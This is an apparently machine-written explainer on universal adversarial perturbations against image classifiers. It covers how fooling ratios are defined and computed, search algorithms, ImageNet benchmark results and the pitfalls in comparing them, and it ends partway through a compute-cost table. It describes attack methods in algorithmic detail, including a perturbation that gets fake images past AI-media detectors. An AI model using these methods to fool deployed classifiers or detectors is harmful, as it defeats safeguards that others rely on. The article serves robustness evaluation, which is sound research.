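# Measuring a model's robustness with universal attacks: what fooling ratios can and cannot show

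## What is a universal attack, and what is a fooling ratio?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and outputs a label, such as "panda" or "school bus". Modern classifiers are mostly neural networks, which engineers train on labelled examples. A universal attack is one fixed pattern of small pixel changes that, when added to pictures, makes the network change its label for most of them. The fooling ratio is the share of pictures whose label changes. Researchers use it to measure how well an attack works, and some also take a higher ratio to mean that the network is more fragile.

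### Adversarial perturbations

An image network receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has three brightness values per pixel, or 150,528 in total, each from 0 to 255. The network computes a score for every possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took one picture at a time and searched for the smallest change to these numbers that would make a network output a label of their choice. For every network and sample they studied, they found a change that was hardly visible. In one set of examples, AlexNet, an image network of the time, labelled a whole column of altered pictures "ostrich". They named such pictures adversarial examples, and the change itself is called an adversarial perturbation. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine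 learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces adversarial examples back to 2004, for simple linear spam filters.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used mostly arithmetic to explain why tiny changes to an input can fool a model. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n input values, and the weights have average size m. An attacker who shifts every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, moves the score by ε × m × n. When n is large, even a tiny ε can move the score a lot. Changing each of 150,528 values by one brightness level moves the score as far as changing a single value of average weight by 150,528 levels, but a single value can change by at most 255. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the same attack to work.

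That reasoning led them to the fast gradient sign method, the simplest gradient-based attack. The gradient is a list with one entry per input value, giving how fast the network's error grows as that value rises. The attacker computes it once and shifts every value by ε in whichever direction raises the error:

r = ε · sign(gradient of the error at x)

In a test on handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and ε set at 0.25, a type of network that normally misread about 1% of digits misread 89.4% of the altered ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a stronger version of the attack that is now in wide use, projected gradient descent (PGD). It takes a small step along the signs of the gradient, brings the result back within the allowed limit if necessary, and repeats. They call PGD a "universal" adversary,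 meaning that it does about as well as any attack that relies on gradients. But PGD computes a new alteration for each picture, so it is a per-instance attack.

### Budgets and access

An attacker with no limits could replace the panda with a photograph of a bus, so every test sets a perturbation budget, the largest change it allows. A norm measures the size of a perturbation by turning a long list of changes into a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 10, the attacker cannot change any pixel by more than 10 (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the ordinary length of a vector. A perturbation can be small in one norm and large in the other. Changing one value from 0 to 255 gives a perturbation of size 255 in both norms, but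 a faint pattern that changes all 150,528 values by 10 has an ℓ∞ size of 10 and an ℓ2 size of about 3,880.

Work on universal attacks mostly uses an ℓ∞ budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, or 10/255 when pixels are rescaled to the range 0 to 1. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) calls this a popular choice. Per-instance tests often use a smaller budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, allows 4/255 on ordinary photographs. The budget for universal attacks is therefore often two and a half times as large, and a reader comparing the two kinds of result has to allow for the difference.

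A test must also specify what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, by NIST's definition, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Such an attacker has to estimate gradients from many queries, or build the perturbation on a different model (the surrogate) and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Cases in between are called gray-box. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to assume a white-box attacker, because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with partial knowledge, and the reverse does not hold.

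### One perturbation for every picture

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether a single perturbation could do the work of thousands. Their paper appeared at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2017, and later authors usually date the discovery to that year. Write k(x) for the label that the network gives to picture x, and v for the perturbation. They call v universal if it meets two conditions:

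‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ

P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn at random from the distribution of natural images

In words, the size of v in the chosen norm is at most ξ, and adding v to a random natural picture changes the label with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ is 0.2, v has to change the label of at least 80% of pictures. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) suggests that the strict name would be "(δ, ξ)-universal", since whether v counts as universal depends on both settings. Many patterns would qualify if ξ were large enough or δ were close to 1.

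A universal attacker chooses the perturbation v before seeing the pictures it will be added to, whereas a per-instance attacker designs a perturbation for a particular picture. The universal attacker can add v even to pictures that did not exist when v was chosen, with no computation beyond the addition.

Neither condition involves the correct label. If the network already mislabels a panda as a sloth, and v changes the label from "sloth" to "bear", the picture counts as fooled.

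### Three ways of counting

Nobody can test all natural images, so researchers estimate the probability in the definition on a finite set. This estimate is the fooling ratio, which many papers call the "fooling rate". Papers often report attack success rate and robust accuracy alongside it. In the table, y is the correct label of x, and r(x) is whatever perturbation the attacker uses on x.

| Measure | In symbols | In words |
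|---|---|---|
| Fooling ratio | share of all x with k(x + v) ≠ k(x) | How many of all the pictures change label when the attacker adds the one perturbation v |
| Attack success rate, over pictures that the model first labels correctly | among x with k(x) = y, the share with k(x + r(x)) ≠ y | How many of the model's correct answers the attack overturns |
| Robust accuracy | share of all x with k(x + r) = y for every r with ‖r‖ₚ ≤ ξ | How many pictures keep their correct label whatever the attacker does within the budget |

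Robust accuracy is hard to compute because its definition covers every r. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is generally intractable, and for the usual norms it is NP-hard even on a network with a single layer. In practice, testers run the strongest attacks they have and report the share of pictures the model still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack can leave it much too high. Mathematical certificates give a lower bound, which is often far below the true value.

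The three measures can give different results for the same attack, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a model labels 750 of 1,000 pictures correctly, and an attacker adds the same perturbation to all 1,000. The perturbation makes 450 of the correct answers wrong and changes 200 of the 250 wrong answers to other wrong answers. The fooling ratio is 650 out of 1,000, or 65%. The attack success rate over initially correct pictures is 450 out of 750, or 60%. The model still labels 300 pictures correctly, so its robust accuracy is at most 30%, and probably lower, since an attacker who tailored a perturbation to each picture might change more of the correct answers. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that attack success rate and measured robust accuracy add up to 100% for a model that makes no mistakes on clean pictures. They don't in this example because the model mislabels 250 clean pictures.

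Readers cannot tell from the name alone which of these a paper has computed. *SAIPAS* (2025), on attacks against radar image recognition, cites Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for the term "fooling rate", but computes it only over pictures that the model labels correctly at first. Its rate therefore matches the middle row of the table. Carlini and colleagues had already observed that papers differ on whether the model must classify the original input correctly.

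For targeted attacks, which aim at one particular label t, the ratio also depends on which pictures are counted. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) leaves out pictures that belong to class t before counting how many the model labels t. Zhang and colleagues define the targeted ratio over all pictures. Under their definition, an accurate model would score about 10% without any attack on a test with ten equally common classes. With a thousand classes, the difference between the two definitions almost disappears.

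### The 2017 result

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested six then state-of-the-art networks on ImageNet, an object-recognition benchmark with millions of images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the benchmark was built. In ImageNet's classification task, a model assigns each image to one of 1,000 categories. For each network, the researchers built a perturbation v from 10,000 training images, about ten per category. Their algorithm went through the images one by one and adjusted v whenever v failed to change the network's label for an image. They then added v to 50,000 validation images that they had not used to build it.

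| Network | Fooling ratio at an ℓ∞ budget of 10 | Fooling ratio at an ℓ2 budget of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |

Both budgets are about 4% of the size of an average image in the same norm, and the paper describes the patterns as quasi-imperceptible. Random noise of comparable size changed far fewer labels. The perturbations worked almost as well on new images as on the images used to build them, with fooling ratios that differed by at most 2.4 percentage points on every network. Even a perturbation built from 500 images, fewer than one per category, changed the label of over 30% of the validation images on GoogLeNet. The pattern built for VGG-19 had a fooling ratio above 53% on each of the other five networks, so keeping a model's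 internals secret may not protect it.

With 50,000 test images and a ratio near 80%, the standard error from sampling is about 0.2 percentage points, so chance in the choice of test images doesn't explain the differences between most rows. Those differences are harder to attribute to robustness, because the ranking of the networks differs between the columns. VGG-16 has the second-lowest fooling ratio in the ℓ∞ column and the highest in the ℓ2 column, while CaffeNet drops from second-highest to fourth-highest. The networks are the same in both columns, but the norm, its budget and the perturbation that the algorithm happened to find are different.

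### A grade for the attack or for the model?

These six networks are old, and none was trained to resist attacks. Models that are trained to resist them are usually judged by their robust accuracy under per-instance attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the 30 defended ImageNet models on RobustBench average 73.1% accuracy on clean images and 46.7% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four per-instance attacks, at a budget of 4/255. On those averages, the attacks overturned a little over a third of the correct answers.

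*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) calls universal perturbations a versatile approach for evaluating robustness. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) argues that their existence reveals systemic vulnerabilities, which an attacker can exploit whatever the input. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) reports an experiment on detectors of AI-generated images in which one perturbation, covering only a band of each image, made the detector pass about 35% of fake images as real. This supports the argument, because the same perturbation exploited a weakness that those fakes shared. But perturbations tailored to each image were more effective, so the 35% figure understates the detector's full vulnerability.

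Carlini and colleagues give three common reasons for testing a model with attacks: to protect it from a real adversary, to find out how badly it can fail in the worst case, and to gauge how far machine perception still is from human perception. They add that the method of a test should depend on the reason for it. A spammer who must prepare one pattern in advance and a laboratory that wants the worst case need to measure different things. Does a single fooling ratio measure a model's robustness at all, and if so, for which of these purposes?

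## How is a universal perturbation computed and tested?

A fooling ratio applies to one perturbation, so it depends on how well the researchers searched for that perturbation. They cannot try every candidate, because if each of a picture's 150,528 values may shift by any whole number from −10 to 10, there are 21^150,528 possible patterns, a number about 199,000 digits long. The highest fooling ratio among these patterns is the worst-case fooling ratio, and any ratio that a search finds is a lower bound on it. Search methods differ in the quantity they try to increase and in how many pictures they need.

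### One picture at a time

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their perturbation v from a set of pictures, in a loop:

1. Start with v = 0 and take the first picture, x.
2. If adding v already changes the label of x, move on to the next picture.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra push r, measured in the ℓ2 norm, that makes k(x + v + r) differ from k(x).
4. Replace v with v + r, and bring the result back within the perturbation budget.
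5. After the last picture, compute the fooling ratio on the whole set. Stop if it has reached the target, and otherwise go through the pictures again.

DeepFool, an earlier attack that computes a separate perturbation for each picture, finds the push r. A network's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two labels tie for the highest score. DeepFool treats the boundary near a picture as flat, which makes the distance to it easy to estimate. For each rival label, it divides the gap between the current label's score and the rival's by the length of the gap's gradient. If the gap is 6 and the gradient has length 3, the boundary is about 2 units away. DeepFool then moves the picture towards the nearest boundary. Because real boundaries curve, one move may not be enough, so it repeats the calculation until the label changes.

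Under an ℓ∞ budget of 10, the algorithm brings v back within the budget by resetting every value above 10 to 10 and every value below −10 to −10. Under an ℓ2 budget, it shrinks the whole pattern. Either correction can undo part of a push, and a push that changes the model's label for one picture can restore the original label of another, so the algorithm usually needs several passes.

The loop stops at a target fooling ratio rather than searching for the highest one. Its result also varies between runs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the pictures five times and got five different perturbations for GoogLeNet. The normalized inner product of every pair was at most 0.1, where 1 means that two patterns point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles.

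### Climbing the average loss

Most later methods improve v on a batch of pictures at once. The obvious quantity to raise would be the fooling ratio itself, but gradients are no help there. A tiny change to v usually changes no labels, so the slope of the count is zero almost everywhere. Researchers therefore raise a smoother quantity, the loss L(x, y), which grows as the network becomes less confident that x has label y:

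maximize (1/n) Σᵢ L(xᵢ + v, yᵢ), subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ ξ

In *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) set yᵢ to the label that the network gives the clean picture. This fits the fooling ratio, which counts changes from that label. Other researchers use the correct label, but if the network already gets a picture wrong, lowering its confidence in the correct label need not change its answer.

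The basic procedure, which Liu, Zhong and colleagues credit to Shafahi and colleagues, is projected gradient descent with one change: the gradient g is an average over a batch of pictures. With steps of size α, clipped to the budget, each update is:

v ← clip(v + α · sign(g))

In their own runs, α was one brightness level and each batch held 250 pictures, so 20 passes over 10,000 pictures took 800 steps.

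The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to label y. It has no upper limit, so a few pictures that v has already fooled badly could dominate the average. Liu, Zhong and colleagues cap the loss at 9, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 8,100. Beyond that point, a picture no longer affects the search, so only the remaining pictures determine how v changes.

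They also found a flaw in the sign step. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is 0.70 in one batch and −0.01 in the next. The sign operation turns these into +1 and −1, so the two steps cancel, even though the gradients sum to 0.69 and the pixel should increase. Larger batches give steadier gradients, but according to them, a search with larger batches tends to settle on patterns that work less well on new pictures. They instead take trial steps on many small batches, add up the raw gradients, and apply the sign once to the sum.

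A universal perturbation can also be trained with losses other than cross-entropy. Weng and colleagues describe margin losses, which widen the gap between the original label's score and the highest score among the other labels, and similarity losses, which make the network's full list of scores less similar to its list for the clean picture. When they compared the losses under the same training set-up, the simplest similarity loss, based on the cosine between the two lists, gave the highest untargeted fooling ratios overall.

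Some researchers train a second network, a generator, instead of adjusting v directly. The generator takes in random numbers and outputs a perturbation, which they scale to the budget. Weng and colleagues found no significant difference in fooling ratio between the two methods. Their survey also classifies a generator as universal if it takes in the picture and produces a different perturbation for each one, because a single trained generator serves every picture. Under Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' definition, which requires a single v, such a generator is a per-instance attack, and its success rate shouldn't be listed alongside fooling ratios.

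### Training on pictures that are harder to fool

A perturbation built from a limited set of pictures may exploit quirks of those pictures. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbation by Adversarial Example*, tried to prevent this by making the pictures harder to fool before training v on them. Their objective has two levels:

max over ‖v‖∞ ≤ ξ of the average over (x, y) of [ min over ‖x\* − x‖₂ ≤ ρ of L(x\* + v, y) ]

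The inner part is a per-instance attack in reverse. It changes each picture x by at most ρ to produce a version x\* with the lowest possible loss, which makes the network more confident in the label. The outer part then searches for a single v that raises the loss even on these altered pictures. Li and colleagues take ten small steps on the pictures and then one step on v, and repeat this for 1,000 rounds with 32 pictures in each. As written, their inner steps compute the gradient at x\* alone and not at x\* + v, so the procedure only approximates the objective. They also add a term that favors a v that makes the network respond similarly to all the pictures in a batch.

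The same method can run without any real pictures by starting from a flat grey image with faint noise and altering it until the network assigns it a randomly chosen label with high confidence. The resulting images mean nothing to a human viewer. To check that the alterations mattered, Li and colleagues replaced them with Gaussian noise of the same size. Without real pictures, the fooling ratio on the VGG-16 network fell from 94.5% to 30.6%. With real pictures, the replacement lowered the ratio by about three percentage points or less on each of five networks. The alterations therefore seem to help mainly by making up for missing data.

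### Singular vectors

A network processes a picture in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, left the labels aside and looked for the v that most disturbs one chosen hidden layer. They expected the disturbance to carry through to the output. For a small v, the change in layer i is nearly linear:

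fᵢ(x + v) − fᵢ(x) ≈ Jᵢ(x) v

Here fᵢ(x) is the layer's list of numbers. The Jacobian Jᵢ(x) is a matrix that records how fast each of those numbers changes with each input value. Adding up over the pictures xⱼ in a batch gives the objective:

maximize Σⱼ ‖Jᵢ(xⱼ) v‖_q^q, subject to ‖v‖ₚ = 1

The solution is called a (p, q)-singular vector. Khrulkov and Oseledets set p to ∞ to match the usual budget. In most experiments they set q to 10, which gives most of the weight to the largest changes in the layer. They solve the problem once for size 1, then multiply the solution by 10 to use the full budget.

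The power method finds the perturbation vector. In its simplest form, with p and q both 2, it multiplies a starting vector by the layer's Jacobian and then by the Jacobian's transpose, rescales the result, and repeats. Each round stretches the vector most in the direction to which the layer is most sensitive. If a round stretches one direction fourfold and leaves another unchanged, then after five rounds a vector that began with equal parts of both contains 1,024 times as much of the first as of the second. For 64 pictures and one early layer of VGG-19, the full Jacobian would take up roughly 30 terabytes, so the program computes only its products with vectors and never stores it.

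A perturbation computed from those 64 pictures changed about 60% of VGG-19's labels on 50,000 pictures, and one computed from 16 pictures did nearly as well. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020) report in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples* that Khrulkov and Oseledets drew the sample from the test data and chose the best layer, p and q by experiments on the same validation set. The overlap of 64 pictures out of 50,000 can change the fooling ratio by at most 0.13 percentage points, but picking the best of many layers after seeing their test scores could inflate it by more.

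Kamath and colleagues use a simpler variant that needs no access to hidden layers. They run an ordinary per-instance attack on each of 64 pictures, rescale each perturbation to length 1, and stack the perturbations as the rows of a matrix. They use the matrix's top singular vector as v, which is the single direction that best lines up with all the perturbations. The method works with the plain gradient, the fast gradient sign method or DeepFool, and samples of 128 or 1,024 pictures gave no better results than 64. Their pictures also came from the validation set. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) keeps the hidden-layer objective of Khrulkov and Oseledets but adds a sparsity limit, so that v can be nonzero in only a few places.

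### Attacks without pictures

An outsider may have a copy of a network but not the pictures that trained it. Data-free attacks build v from the network alone, usually by driving its layers to respond too strongly. The first of them, Fast Feature Fool, fed the perturbation to the network by itself and raised the activations, which are the numbers that each layer passes on. Its successor, GD-UAP, adds v to random noise z. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, write its objective in a form equivalent to this:

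maximize the average over z of Σᵢ log ‖Aᵢ(z + v)‖₂, subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ ξ

Aᵢ stands for the activations of layer i. Because of the logarithm, doubling the activations of any layer adds the same amount to the total, so a layer with large activations cannot dominate it. According to Weng and colleagues, v soon exceeds the budget during this search, and GD-UAP then halves it and continues. The objective uses no labels. The method relies on the hypothesis that very strong activations will mask the features of a real picture, which can only be tested on real pictures.

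In *TRM-UAP*, Liu, Feng and colleagues changed what the search raises. Many networks apply a rectifier after each convolution, the step that scans for local patterns. The rectifier passes positive values on and sets negative ones to zero. GD-UAP therefore responds only to the positive values, whereas TRM-UAP also shrinks the negative ones:

maximize Σ (i ≤ a) log ‖Cᵢ⁺‖₂ − α Σ (i ≤ b) log ‖Cᵢ⁻‖₂

Cᵢ⁺ and Cᵢ⁻ are the positive and negative parts of the convolution output in layer i, and α sets the weight of the negative parts. Shrinking the negative values makes some that were just below zero positive, and later steps can then enlarge them. The numbers a and b exclude the deeper layers, because early layers detect generic patterns that differ less between networks. If a covers every layer and b is zero, the objective reduces to that of GD-UAP. The inputs are noise and artificial jigsaw images,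 which become more complex as the search goes on.

Liu, Feng and colleagues chose α and the two cut-offs separately for each network. For ResNet-152 they dropped the last 70% of layers from the positive sum, and for AlexNet they dropped none. This is fair for building the strongest attack, but it makes comparisons between networks less reliable, because a network whose settings suit it better will look more fragile.

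Lee and colleagues' method builds on the fact that a network may label a whole perturbation "safe" (the kind with a lock) but label crops of it "brain coral", "puck" or "slot". The pattern therefore contains some of the variety that random noise lacks. The method adds noise to the current v, cuts out random regions, enlarges them to full size, and uses them as training pictures. It rotates, rescales or shuffles each picture, and gives more weight to those for which adding v has hardly changed the network's output.

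A "data-free" method uses no real pictures in its objective, but it may use them to decide when to stop. TRM-UAP periodically measures the fooling ratio of the current v on a substitute dataset and stops when the ratio no longer improves. Lee and colleagues' procedure includes a similar check.

### Searching without gradients

All these methods compute gradients, which requires white-box access. A search that uses only the network's outputs can instead estimate gradients by comparing the loss at nearby points. *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* (2025) tests this approach on a classifier of single-channel images, with a separate perturbation for each of three classes. A perturbation that has to work on only one class is universal in a narrower sense than one that has to work on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so a high success rate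 is less surprising.

*Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) uses a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of up to 50 candidate perturbations. Each candidate's score is the share of a batch of 64 pictures that the network gets wrong, minus a penalty if the candidate exceeds a size limit. High-scoring candidates become parents. Each offspring takes every value at random from one parent or the other, and then the algorithm replaces a few values with new random ones and sets others to zero. The size limit tightens over 64 generations. The batch changes every four generations, because a single batch would produce a pattern specialized to those 64 pictures, while a new batch every generation made the scores too erratic to guide the search.

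Wang and colleagues built a perturbation on GoogLeNet that cut the network's accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6%. These accuracies imply a fooling ratio of at least 29.2%, because every picture that went from right to wrong also changed its label. The perturbation also transferred to ResNet-50 and to ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which is a newer type of network than most universal-attack tests use.

The size of the perturbation is harder to compare with the usual budget because Wang and colleagues report it as a mean squared error, which is below 50 on the 0 to 255 scale. Shifting every value by 10 gives a mean squared error of 100, so their perturbation is fainter on average, but it could still change some pixels by more than 10.

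Their illustration of the search also shows why a test needs a comparison with random noise. In the first generation, when the patterns were still close to random, the misclassification score was 0.516, or 33 of 64 pictures. In the last generation it was 0.547, or 35 of 64, on a different batch. Over the run, the search made the pattern fainter, reducing its ℓ2 norm from about 110 to about 40. Without a test of random noise at the final size, nobody can tell how much of the final misclassification came from the pattern's design.

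### The usual test

For ImageNet, most researchers keep the 2017 set-up: 10,000 training pictures to build the perturbation v, 50,000 validation pictures to test it, and an ℓ∞ budget of 10. Liu, Zhong and colleagues describe the current version as using five networks, all trained without any defence: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. For each network, researchers report the fooling ratio of the perturbation built on it, and they also report the average over all five. They measure transfer by testing each perturbation on the other four networks. In a further test, they build the perturbation from 500 pictures.

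Papers that share the budget and the validation set can still differ in other respects:

| Source | Pictures used to build v | Limit on size | Results given as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | 10,000 from the training set | ℓ∞ of 10, or ℓ2 of 2,000 | One figure per network |
| Khrulkov and Oseledets | 64 | ℓ∞ of 10 | One figure per network and layer |
| Kamath and colleagues | 64 from the validation set | ℓ2, at several sizes | One figure per network and size |
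| Li and colleagues | Training pictures, or none | ℓ∞ of 10 | Mean and spread over five runs |
| Liu, Zhong and colleagues | 10,000 or 500 from the training set | ℓ∞ of 10 | One figure per network |
| Liu, Feng and colleagues | None | ℓ∞ of 10 | Mean and spread over five runs |
| Wang and colleagues | 64 at a time, changed every four generations | Penalty above a shrinking limit | Accuracy before and after |

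Perturbation budgets can't be compared directly when papers scale pixel values differently. Kamath and colleagues test an ℓ2 size of 18 and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use 2,000, but both are about 4% of the ℓ2 size of an average image. The numbers differ because Kamath and colleagues measured the perturbation v after the preprocessing that rescales pixel values for the network.

Copying results from one paper to another adds further errors. Liu, Zhong and colleagues took their white-box figures for earlier methods from the original papers, and they list 93.3% for the 2017 algorithm on AlexNet. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported that figure for CaffeNet, a close variant. When Liu, Zhong and colleagues ran the algorithm on AlexNet themselves for their transfer test, they got 86.5%. For GD-UAP on VGG-16, Li and colleagues list 63.1%, while Liu, Feng and colleagues got 90.0% when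 they reran the method under their own set-up. Comparisons between two networks are therefore more reliable when the figures come from the same code and settings.

Testing a defence also requires computing a new perturbation for the defended network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave VGG-F extra training on perturbed pictures, then computed a new perturbation for the retrained network. The fooling ratio was 76.2%, down from 93.7% before the extra training. If they had reused a perturbation from the training, they would have tested only whether the network had learned to ignore that pattern.

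A researcher who wants a fooling ratio that others can interpret should do at least the following:

- Build v on one set of pictures, choose the settings on a second, and test on a third. Otherwise the ratio partly reflects a fit to the test pictures.
- Repeat the whole search about five times, with new random starts and picture orders, and report the mean and the spread. Each run finds a different perturbation, and a single run may be lucky.
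- State the norm, the budget, the pixel scale, and any resizing or clipping. The same number can stand for very different changes.
- Add random noise of the same size to the same pictures. Some labels change under any disturbance, and the attack deserves credit only for the rest.
- Run a strong per-instance attack on the same model and pictures at the same budget. A model can resist every shared pattern that a search finds and still fail when the attacker tailors the change to each picture.

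## Why measure with one perturbation instead of many, and is it cheaper?

If a careful test already includes a per-instance attack, a universal attack is worth running only if it adds something. Li and colleagues write in their abstract that universal attacks evaluate robustness "from a more effective and accurate perspective", and Liu, Feng and colleagues write that they enable "a more efficient and accurate evaluation". Neither paper tests these claims. Both compare the fooling ratios of universal attacks with one another, but they don't estimate the same networks' robustness with per-instance attacks or compare how much computation the two kinds of attack need. Showing that one estimate is more accurate than another would also require a true value to compare both with, and neither paper names one.

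Measuring with one universal perturbation instead of a separate one for each image could have three advantages, and it could have any one of them without the others. It might take less compute. It might better show weaknesses that belong to the model rather than to individual images. It might also be closer to what real attackers can do, since they often cannot compute a perturbation for each input in real time, as Xu and Singh argue in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024).

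### A weakness of the model or of the picture?

A per-instance attack may change the label of a picture simply because that picture lay close to a decision boundary. This explanation is less plausible when one pattern changes the labels of 80% of pictures, which is the intuition behind the claim that universal attacks give a better view of the model. Li and colleagues go further and write that data-free attacks, which use no pictures, focus on "the real vulnerability of the learned model".

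They do offer some evidence, which comes from correlating the scores that a network gives to a picture with v added and the scores it gives to v alone. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly. For perturbations built with real pictures, the average correlation over 50,000 validation pictures ranged from 0.65 on ResNet-152 to 0.90 on VGG-19. In their VGG-16 example, the scores for a per-instance perturbation did not match those for the attacked picture in this way. So the network seems to respond more to the universal pattern than to the picture. This supports the idea that a universal attack exploits something in the model, but it doesn't show how much of the model's total weakness is of this kind, or whether per-instance attacks exploit the same weaknesses.

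A more practical argument is that per-instance attacks are often too successful to be informative. According to Li and colleagues, a standard per-instance attack can reach a success rate of nearly 100% in a few steps. If every undefended network scores close to 100%, the test cannot rank them. The universal attacks in the 2017 experiment produced a wider spread, with fooling ratios from 77.8% to 93.7% across six networks.

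But a tester can also solve this problem by shrinking the perturbation budget. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) note in *Universal Adversarial Training* that a per-instance budget of 2 is often enough to do considerable damage to an ordinary ImageNet classifier, whereas universal attacks usually use 10. Better still, the tester can measure accuracy across all budgets. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) search for the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify each picture, then plot the share of pictures still classified correctly at every budget. Two networks that both fail completely at a budget of 10 may have quite different curves between 0 and 2.

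### The worst case for each picture

Many researchers who test defences think of robustness as a worst-case property of each input. Carlini and colleagues give this as one common definition of the quantity to measure:

average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ within the budget of L(f(x′), y) ]

Here f(x′) is the network's output for the altered picture. Xu and Singh point out that a universal attack reverses the order of maximizing and averaging by looking for the one change with the highest average loss across pictures. On the worst-case view, a network fails on a picture if any allowed change fools it, whether or not that change also fools it on other pictures.

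Ordinary testing misses rare failures, which is one reason to care about the worst case. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, but an attacker who searches for one may find it. If even a determined attacker can't find a failure, that is strong evidence that unforeseen accidents won't cause one either. A failed universal attack gives weaker evidence, because its search favors changes that affect many pictures over changes that affect only a few.

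*New CleverHans Feature* (2018), a note on a library of attack software, criticizes tables that give one error rate per attack and treat the highest as the worst case. Suppose a tester runs 50 attacks and each fools the model on a different 2% of the pictures. Every row of the table shows an error rate of 2%, but the true worst-case error rate is 100%, because every picture is misclassified under one of the attacks. The remedy is to pick the strongest attack separately for each picture. A universal test is like a very long version of the original table, with one row for every possible perturbation, and the worst-case fooling ratio is the highest value in it. Even a perfect search for v would therefore give the wrong quantity if the goal is to measure worst-case error.

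The same objection applies, in a milder form, to robust accuracy, which is still an average over pictures. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, argue that a high average gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack. They picked training pictures that seemed to lie close to a decision boundary, changed each one's label to the runner-up class, and trained the network on the result. They then attacked these pictures to make the network return the original label. With 1% of the training set relabelled and an attack budget of 8/255, attacks on an adversarially trained network succeeded on 36.82% of the ordinary pictures it classified correctly, but restored the original label on 91.10% of the relabelled pictures it had learned.

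This comparison is somewhat unfair because the relabelled pictures still look like their original class, so the attack was pushing the network towards an answer that the rest of its training supports. The 91.10% therefore isn't an estimate of how vulnerable any natural picture is. But the experiment shows how far the success rate on a hand-picked group can be from the average. A universal attack isn't designed to find such groups, because it searches for a change that works on most pictures.

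### Counting gradients

The claim that universal attacks need less computation is easier to check. Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) write in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: A Survey* that universal attacks are much more efficient than per-instance attacks because one vector fools all the images. Liu, Feng and colleagues also note that the computation needed for a per-instance attack grows with the number of images.

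Most of the computation in either kind of attack goes into gradients. The gradient for one picture, called an image-gradient here, takes a forward pass through the network and a backward pass from the error to the pixels. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) counts forward and backward passes rather than steps, because some attacks make several passes in each step. An image-gradient counts as two passes.

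Li and colleagues' search computes 11 gradients per picture for each update of v, ten for the inner steps and one for v itself. Shafahi and colleagues' basic procedure has no inner steps, and they made ten passes over 5,000 pictures. The table compares these two searches with a per-instance attack of 100 steps.

| Attack | Calculation | Image-gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Universal, Li and colleagues | 1,000 updates × 32 pictures × 11 | 352,000 |
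| Universal, Shafahi and colleagues | 5,000 pictures × 10 rounds | 50,000 |
| Per-instance, all 50,000 validation pictures | 50,000 × 100 steps | 5,000,000 |
| Per-instance, random 5,000 pictures | 5,000 × 100 steps | 500,000 |
| Per-instance, random 1,000 pictures | 1,000 × 100 steps | 100,000 |

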